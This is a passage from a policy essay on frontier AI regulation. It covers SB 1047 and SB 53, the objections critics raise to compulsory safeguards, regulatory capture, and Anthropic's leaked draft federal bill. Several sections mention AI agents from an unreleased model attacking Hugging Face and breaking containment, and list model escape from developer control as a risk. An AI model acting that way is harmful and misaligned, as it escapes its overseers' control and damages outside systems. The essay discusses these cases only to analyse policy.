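King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of explicit penalties. A heavily polluting company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little. The study covers only pollution, so Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, AI's equivalent, averaged 74 per cent in Wang and colleagues' scores, compared with 41 per cent for the other signatories, but those scores measure what companies publish. Responsible Care's members would probably also have beaten their competitors if King and Lenox had scored their published environmental policies.

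King and Lenox could measure conduct because a 1986 law required plants to report their toxic releases to the government every year. Without those reports, nobody could have shown that the voluntary programme wasn't working. Researchers have no comparable records for AI, although the incident reports required by state laws may in time provide some. People who believe the industry's norms work well therefore have a reason to support mandatory reporting, which would let them prove it.

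John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett examined delay in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens can campaign for a law, but campaigning is expensive. Companies can discourage them by voluntarily improving until a law is no longer worth campaigning for. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the citizens and the campaign would cost them 4, for a net gain of 6. If the companies voluntarily make improvements worth 7, a law would add only 3, less than the cost of the campaign, so the citizens don't campaign. The companies have prevented a law, and the citizens are still better off, with 7 instead of 6.

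So a norm that blocks legislation isn't necessarily bad for the public. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found some evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law. Toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests companies clean up more when they expect a campaign.

The good result depends on citizens knowing what they are getting and companies continuing to provide it. If the public believes the voluntary measures are worth 7 when they are worth 3, people don't campaign, and they get 3 instead of the 6 they could have had. The same happens if companies provide 7 until the campaigners give up and then cut back to 3. Both problems can arise with AI, because outsiders can't see most of what developers do and four leading companies have already weakened their pledges to pause.

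The threat of a law may also explain the timing of AI companies' promises better than the content of those promises does. Anthropic dropped its pledge when it saw little prospect of federal rules, and cited the political climate as a reason. Six companies signed the accord after a summer of demands for legislation. The Hugging Face attack could explain the accord equally well, since it alarmed both the companies and their critics. But if the threat of a law is the main cause, a government that promises never to regulate removes much of the reason to keep voluntary commitments.

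This is close to Mingyan Liu's complaint in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). "Soft law" means frameworks and codes that nobody can enforce directly. Liu accepts that soft law is quick to make and that companies cooperate more readily when they help to write it. She objects to leaving it in place permanently, which she thinks could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability. She was writing in early September, before the accord, about a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and that rules out any compulsory licence.

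Liu's fear fits Congress better than the states. California made company frameworks a legal requirement about two years after Anthropic published the first one. Congress has passed no frontier AI law in the three years since companies made voluntary promises to the White House that were meant to last until regulation arrived. The accord's signatories also accepted that writing their commitments into law may eventually make sense, but they set no date.

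## The costs critics expect from compulsory safeguards

A critic can accept that frontier models are dangerous and that companies break promises, and still think a law would do more harm than good. Such critics expect compulsory safeguards to delay useful models, burden small firms, discourage developers from publishing their models, help China catch up, or fix rules in place before anyone understands the technology. In the United States, they also worry about the cost of obeying a different law in every state. Most of these objections came up in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047. Legislators amended the bill several times, so it is a good test of which objections redrafting can answer.

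### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. On the chips common at the time, 10^26 operations took very roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour, so at first the two thresholds would have covered much the same models. But as computing became cheaper, the same training run would eventually have cost only $70 million, and the bill would no longer have applied to it.

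Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Such harm included helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The largest fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. For a first violation, they could have reached 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, or about $10 million for a model just above the cost threshold.

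Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and in a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation." According to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), others opposed it because they thought that its definition of an advanced model was technically poor, that it would burden small start-ups and universities, and that it was unfair to hold developers responsible for harmful applications that other people build.

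Andrew Ng also made the argument about unfairness, comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, he argued, they would stop making useful motors. The comparison fits most uses of AI, but not some of the harms in the bill. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with biological weapons, though not with perfect reliability, while nobody can build a motor that won't run inside a bomb. The bill also required reasonable care, so a developer who took it would not have been liable for every misuse.

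Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose labelled image collection, ImageNet, helped start the current AI boom, defended universities and open models in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024. She objected to making developers liable for other people's misuse and to the "kill switch", which she thought would devastate open-source development. Nine days later Wiener amended the bill heavily, and some of the objections people still repeat are about text he removed.

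| Objection | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake in a safety statement could be a crime | Developers certified compliance under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Nobody can guarantee that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| A new regulator would have too much power | A Frontier Model Division | No division, but a nine-member board |
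| Small developers could come under the bill | No minimum training cost | Minimum of $100 million, or $10 million for modifying a covered model |
| Nobody can switch off published copies | A broad duty to be able to shut models down | A duty limited to copies the developer controls |
| Developers answer for what others do to their models | Yes | Yes, unless the other party spent more than $10 million on the changes |

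Wiener said he had narrowed the shutdown duty before Li wrote. Her objection to liability still held after the August amendments, because a company that published its model's weights would have remained responsible for a copy that someone else had altered for a few thousand dollars. The company would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also thought it might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models could be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

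Newsom's complaint about model size conflicts with the concerns of critics on Li's side. They worried that the bill would reach start-ups and universities, while he worried that it left out smaller models, and covering those models would have brought in more start-ups and universities. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Li was not against all regulation. After the veto, Newsom asked her and two colleagues to lead a working group on frontier models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), the group's draft report urged lawmakers to anticipate dangers nobody had yet imagined. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out that June, three months before SB 53 became law. SB 53 has no yearly audit, shutdown duty or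 new liability for other people's misuse, so it avoids the parts of SB 1047 that Li had attacked.

### Delay

The best-known version of this objection comes from David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's adviser on AI. He made it on the podcast *All-In*, in an episode that Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) dates to 21 August 2026. He was attacking a proposal for a body like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, to test and approve AI models before release. Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans get driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in a queue, that this would "slow us down horribly", and that China would win, according to a transcript by the website Freedom Bunker.

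Critics reasonably worry that models would have to queue for mandatory testing. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. An agency with enough staff to test 26 models a year could keep up with 20 submissions a year, but with 30, the backlog would grow by four models and the wait by about eight weeks every year.

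Sacks also said that the federal agencies that approve medicines and aircraft take years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that medicines typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he worries that this will delay treatments AI discovers. But clinical trials take up most of that time. After the trials, the American regulator aims to decide an ordinary application in about ten months. Testers can examine a model in days or weeks, so there is no reason to expect a wait of years unless the agency is very short of staff. Even ten months would be disastrous for a developer, though, because its rivals would have released several newer models by then.

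Evidence of what happens when officials block a model is limited. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that bypass such blocks, which probably explains part of the recovery. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Washington's brief ban on foreign use of an Anthropic model in June 2026 was one reason the British government began to study how much losing access would hurt. The government was concerned about productivity and about companies having to defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks without the best models. Delaying access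 to a model to protect the public can therefore leave some people more exposed to such attacks.

A legislature could prevent queues by letting a company release its model if the agency misses a deadline, as OpenAI has proposed, but an overworked agency would then let dangerous models through. The legislature could instead give the agency more staff, perhaps at the developers' expense, or license several private testers. A law like SB 53 doesn't create queues, because it doesn't require anyone to wait for approval.

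### Burdens on small firms

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, explains in its comments on AI regulation that legal review and documentation cost much the same whatever a company's size, so they burden small companies more and can keep them out of the market. For example, if complying with a law took 20 specialists at $400,000 a year each, the total of $8 million would be 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, but about 0.01 per cent for one with $65 billion, which was Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026.

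Supporters of mandatory safeguards usually reply that small companies can be exempted. Amodei told his critics that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier companies while favouring their smaller competitors, and that many of the laws it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Kahn adds that a regulated market can still have plenty of competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must follow food safety rules. However, restaurants are much cheaper to start than AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about markets that already have only a handful of competitors.

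An exemption doesn't help a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" will keep newcomers out. But a newcomer has to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for computing before it can train a frontier model, so another $8 million a year for compliance is unlikely to decide whether it enters. Delay could matter more, because a start-up that has spent everything on one model may go bankrupt while it waits for approval, whereas an established company can live on its existing products.

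Exemptions also don't protect small companies that merely use frontier models. A law that delays a model or makes it more expensive affects every start-up that builds on it.

### What compliance has cost so far

Most published cost figures are estimates made before a law took effect, and most are about the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission had paid for the study behind this estimate and was trying to get the law passed.

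The Center for Data Innovation, part of a larger think tank that takes money from technology companies, used the same study to predict that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the prediction misused their numbers, because it applied the cost for a company starting from nothing to companies that already did much of the work. Neither side's forecast covered the cost of rules for frontier models, which weren't yet in the act.

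There appear to be no published figures for what companies have spent on complying with those rules or with SB 53. The nearest evidence is the cost of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. It did this voluntarily, but a law that required the same work from every developer would presumably cost each of them a comparable amount, which is much more than it costs to write and publish a framework.

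SB 53 has had no obvious effect on growth. It took effect in January 2026, and by August Anthropic's revenue pace was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, Kahn reports. We can't know how fast the company would have grown without the law, but that figure is hard to reconcile with a serious burden. However, the law requires little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* criticizes California, New York and Illinois for not requiring that a developer's safety practices be adequate. If SB 53 costs little partly because it is weak, its low cost is poor evidence of what a stronger law would cost.

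Privacy law provides serious evidence that a heavier regulatory burden can reduce innovation, even when the law is well meant. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied about four million apps in Google's store before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. They found that the regulation drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half. But the GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, including one-person app developers, while SB 53's main duties apply to a few very large companies. The GDPR's effects are therefore a better guide to what would happen if legislators followed Newsom's advice and stopped exempting small models than to the effects of SB 53.

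### Openly released models

Sacks regards models with published weights as an American advantage. The description of a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), a November interview with him, calls open source "America's secret weapon". He later wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

The developer of an open model can't carry out some safeguards. It can't monitor how other people use their copies, restore refusals that someone has trained out of the model, or withdraw a copy that turns out to be dangerous. If the law requires these things, or holds the developer responsible for the results, the developer's safest course is not to publish the weights. Researchers and start-ups then have to rent access from a few companies. SB 1047 would have tested this prediction, but it never took effect.

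Whether that outcome would be bad depends on how dangerous the model is. Losing open access to an ordinary model would do real harm for little benefit. But if a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, nobody can recall it once it is published. That is a reason not to publish it, and a law that discouraged publication would be working as intended. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he argued that a model's power matters much more than whether it is open.

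Legislators can also reduce the burden on open models by choosing duties that developers can meet without controlling every copy of a model. Developers can test a model as easily before publishing it as before selling access to it, and SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties don't depend on controlling the copies either.

### Rules written too early

Rules tend to last, because companies organise their work around them and legislatures are slow to revisit a subject. If legislators misjudge a new technology, companies may spend years meeting requirements that prevent little harm, and may avoid better designs that the legislators didn't foresee. For this reason, Thierer's *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a period in which governments hold off on new AI rules.

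The Regulatory Review's *Compiling the Future of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulation* attributes a similar argument to Li and two Stanford colleagues, Christopher Manning and Anka Reuel. According to its summary, they warn that federal regulation could undermine American leadership by locking in rigid rules before key technologies have matured, and they prefer voluntary governance combined with existing industry-specific rules. In their chapter, the Stanford survey that lists the objections to SB 1047, they also expect AI researchers and companies to strongly resist mandatory regimes, even ones meant to prevent catastrophe. They consider rules for specific applications easier to introduce because fields such as medicine and finance already have regulators.

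The EU AI Act shows how AI can change faster than legislation. The Commission's draft of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models, which now worry them most. If the Act had become law in 2021, they would have had to amend it, which would have delayed the new rules.

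Amodei accepts much of this argument for 2023 and 2024. He writes that nobody knew then exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws at first. Amodei thinks the dangers are now specific enough for compulsory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

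Some rules go out of date more slowly than others. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target uses and effects, and rely only sparingly on technical proxies for risk, such as the amount of computing used in training. Newsom gave similar advice. This approach works well for a biased hiring tool, but less well for loss of control inside a company, where a model can cause harm before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A law against dangers like that has to apply to the developer, which is hard to do without some technical threshold. Winter and Bullock want governments to start building the capacity to regulate now, because it takes a long time. Building that capacity commits governments to any particular rule much less than passing one would.

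### Different laws in different states

Thierer warned Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that many American states were adopting European-style rules, and that the combined state rules could be even more costly and confusing than Europe's. A company that serves the whole country has to follow every state's law and keep track of the changes. A small company may find it cheaper to avoid some states.

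The cost of complying with several states' laws depends on whether the laws contradict one another. If they don't, a company can often follow the strictest version everywhere. For example, a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's longer one. Some duties do add to the cost, such as New York's disclosure statement and Illinois's audit, but if more states require audits, a company still needs only one, provided the states accept the same auditor and report.

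Thierer's argument would be much stronger if 20 states each required their own tests before release, or if one state required something another prohibited. It is also stronger for the many state bills on other uses of AI, since there is no reason to expect them to be as similar as the frontier laws are.

A federal law could override the state laws, but its terms are hard to agree on. A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that Congress shouldn't settle the matter all at once. It finds that the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies step by step, with the federal government overriding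 narrow groups of state laws after seeing how they worked. This approach would give companies less certainty in the meantime, but it would let states discover mistakes before the whole country adopted them.

### Losing ground to China

Critics argue that an American law would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. If the American lead is small, China would overtake the United States, gain military and economic power from having the best AI, and might be less careful with it. The law would then make even its supporters less safe. Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct" when ChinaTalk asked him about it.

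The argument that safeguards would shrink the American lead applies to some more than others. Publishing a framework hardly slows a developer, and protecting model weights helps preserve the lead by stopping foreign competitors from stealing them. The argument is strongest against waiting periods and powers to block, which Amodei has since proposed. In November 2026 he said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and described even Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial".

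Sacks is probably right to assume that China won't adopt the same constraints, but Chinese developers do face rules. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Kahn notes that China's rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are also stricter than American ones. These rules are mainly meant to control content and don't cover models that a company uses only in-house, so they are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities. Still, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the American frontier in January 2025 while working under them. Compulsory checks before release evidently don't prevent a country from catching up, though they may have slowed China down.

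Amodei's answer is to combine safeguards with export controls on advanced chips. In the ChinaTalk interview, he imagined that the United States was two years ahead of China and could use six months of that lead to make its own models safe. Restricting China's supply of chips would widen the lead and leave more time for safety work. His later essays keep this combination, and he now wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

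Chinese executives have given some support to the claim that chips are the bottleneck. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. But according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese companies have responded to the controls by making their models more efficient, which weakens the effect of any later restriction.

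Companies also get around the controls. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes an active black market in banned chips, where new front companies appear faster than officials can list the old ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities from more than 16 million exchanges. In its preferred scenario, Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, forecasts that the United States will close these loopholes and have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

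If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, slowing American companies would partly slow Chinese ones too. If an American model came out three months late, Chinese companies would have to wait three months longer to copy it. The gap would still narrow, because Chinese companies also do plenty of original work, but by less than the full delay.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nvidia argues that refusing to sell chips to China creates customers for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expects the critical period for AI to be over by 2030. Refusing to sell chips therefore makes most sense to people who expect very powerful AI soon, while someone who expects it in 2045 has more reason to worry about Huawei.

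Amodei's plan has become harder to carry out since that interview because the American lead over China has shrunk. He proposed using a quarter of a two-year lead for safety, but a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months is only about 6 to 13 weeks. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days (9 to 13 weeks) would apply again to each much more capable model. Each wait would set developers back by less than its full length, because they could keep working with their older models. But unless export controls widen the lead or China accepts similar limits, the United States could lose its lead after only a few such waits.

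The China argument also counts against voluntary restraint. According to the Stanford University survey, companies, like governments, will hesitate to restrict their own research if they are worried about less constrained foreign rivals. A company also cannot limit a rival's supply of chips, as a government can.

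## Accusations of self-interest and regulatory capture

Sacks objected to a testing agency for AI partly because of the queues it would create and partly because of who would gain from them. Freedom Bunker reports that he predicted "pure regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its competitors. Some of the strongest supporters of strict rules also accuse Anthropic of capture, but they think its lobbyists are trying to keep the rules weak.

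### Capture that makes rules and capture that prevents them

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms, so they lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to bother fighting it. One of his examples was the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

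Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules often have sincere supporters too. His example was laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern explains how a rule gets passed, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it.

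In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers.

Capture can also result in weak rules or none. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make regulation weaker than the public interest would require. Concern about capture can therefore be a reason to want fewer rules, if the concern is about Stigler's kind, or stronger ones, if it is about Carpenter's. A company can also attempt both kinds at once by seeking a law that burdens its rivals but hardly constrains the company itself.

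### The accusation that laboratories exaggerate the danger

In October 2023 LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. He worried most about openly released models, which Meta was publishing. In June 2025 Huang said that Amodei considers AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

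The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan to slow the AI industry down would protect Anthropic from start-ups and open models, because only established companies could afford to comply.

The rules Anthropic has supported, such as SB 53, mostly leave small companies alone, which weakens the accusation. A company seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors would be unlikely to ask for rules that burden only the largest firms. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 proposed covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

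The spending test does give Sacks's argument some support, though. A well-funded start-up with no sales could spend $1 billion a year on research, and SB 53 would not class it as a large developer. Few companies fit that description, but they are among the most likely to challenge Anthropic.

Another version of the charge is that a laboratory might want a federal law so that it could defend itself in court by saying it had passed the official tests. This version is closer to Huang's view that existing law already holds companies responsible. Anthropic publicly opposes such protection. It wrote in June that compliance should not "confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. The charge is therefore hard to apply to Anthropic, unless its lobbyists ask for something else in private.

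### The accusation that companies praise safety and lobby against law

*TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The report came a month after Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. When SB 53 came up for a vote a year later, the company warned legislators that they might create "the CEQA of AI innovation", according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). CEQA is a California environmental law that critics blame for decades of lawsuits over new housing.

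Anthropic's record is more mixed. It asked for major changes to SB 1047, including the removal of most pre-harm enforcement, and then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which he called "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. Three months later Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

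The endorsement required little of Anthropic, which argued, Albergotti notes, that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did. In its announcement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. Supporting such a law is weak evidence that a company would accept one that required it to change its practices.

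### Anthropic's draft bill

A better test came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers, submit to independent evaluation and report serious incidents. Critics mostly accepted these binding duties but objected to four other provisions.

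Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster involving at least 51 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) lists a fourth source, automated research that makes the other three worse.

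The draft's numbers come from California's SB 53, where they define which risks a company must plan for and describe. The draft uses them to determine when officials may act, and also requires the risk to be imminent. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable model in a year would belong in a Californian safety framework, but it probably wouldn't meet the draft's condition for a halt. Mother Jones objects that the government couldn't use this power against a model that threatened only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud, either.

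Under the leaked Anthropic draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington to order it. The draft would forbid any other federal agency or officer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the department would have to show in detail why nothing milder would work, and the judge would owe its view no deference and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He concluded that passing the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduced Calvin's comments in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

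Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result, which Illinois's audit law also allows under a similar condition. But an evaluator paid this way may still have a reason to be lenient, because it hopes to keep the client. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year.

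Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Those subjects make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said the draft was weaker than existing state laws in places, including on internal use and reporting deadlines.

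Anthropic's own June framework and the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, are the obvious things to compare it with.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | A range of options, from an agency acting directly to one that must sue, with temporary orders possible in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
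| Who can be an evaluator | Someone free of major conflicts of interest; the government should explore licences | Someone with a licence | Someone registered with the Commerce Department |
| When federal law overrides state law | Only if it is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then narrowly | On a narrower range of subjects than in Anthropic's draft, according to Mowshowitz | On risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

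The row on evaluators is the most awkward for Anthropic. In June it warned that developers might shop around for the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The draft that went to Congress four months later included no solution to this problem.

### The company's defence

The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson who called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a fuller answer on 18 October, writing that the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Cimino's answer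 with objections.

He argued that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill unless it limits regulation somewhere, so passing a strong national standard may require limiting state laws in exchange. The draft would still let states protect children and whistleblowers, and would preserve liability under state common law. He promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

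Cimino said of the court order that the power to halt a model is substantial and that someone should guard against its abuse. Anthropic has particular reason to think so, since the Pentagon banned the company in February and the federal government blocked its most advanced models in June. Its wish to involve a judge is self-interested, but many lawyers would advise the same for any company that had angered a president. Cimino added that the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls.

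Mowshowitz replied that courts can take their time weighing costs and benefits when the danger is an ordinary workplace hazard, but that a lost model may be impossible to recover. He would let officials halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. In June, Anthropic had listed nearly the same arrangement as one of its options, in which temporary orders would lapse unless a court upheld them, so a compromise was available.

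Cimino also pointed out two ways the draft responds to the Hugging Face attack. A court could stop a developer from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, and a developer would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Mowshowitz complained that an attack like July's would trigger nothing because it fell far below $1 billion. His complaint seems right about halting a model, but not about the reporting requirement.

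Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic then agreed to revise the draft. Sacks meanwhile made the opposite criticism, that the draft's lower threshold for a frontier model could apply to much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Such a broad reach would be surprising if the draft kept the framework's size tests, which cover only the largest developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

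Anthropic's draft fits the theory that companies try to weaken regulation much better than the theory that they use it to exclude rivals. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would presumably give the regulator strong powers to make rules. The draft gave the regulator almost no such powers and made it hard to stop any company, including Anthropic.

### Bullock in October and November

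The assessment by Charlie Bullock of LawAI is useful because he judged the draft on its wording before he judged the company. He had also already commented on a similar bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, published in July (Bullock, 2026), he called an earlier Obernolte-Trahan draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, called that earlier draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

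In October, Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company some credit for going further than other frontier developers. He preferred its provisions on evaluators' access to information and continuous employment, but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns, at a time when the politics had moved towards safety. He acknowledged that someone who takes safety seriously might limit those two powers because a hostile president could easily abuse them. He later added that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

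By 30 November Bullock was much harsher. Amodei had just published an essay setting out five principles, which would let officials block training and leave states largely free to go further. Bullock called the essay very good, but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the company had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which attempted none of what the essay described. In the full post, which Common Dreams reproduces, he rejected the explanation that the draft was a mistake and argued that Anthropic wanted to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible.

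His October and November assessments differ partly because he first compared the draft with what other companies had offered, then with Amodei's own words. But his November summary of the draft, as a bill under which nobody could constrain the developers in any way, is hard to reconcile with "pretty reasonable". He also wrote that everything in Anthropic's past lobbying fits his reading, but the campaign against the ten-year moratorium doesn't easily fit it, because a company that wanted as little oversight as possible would have welcomed ten years without state laws.

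To find out who is right, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicted that the company would oppose it and said he would love to be wrong.

### What researchers have found about companies' influence

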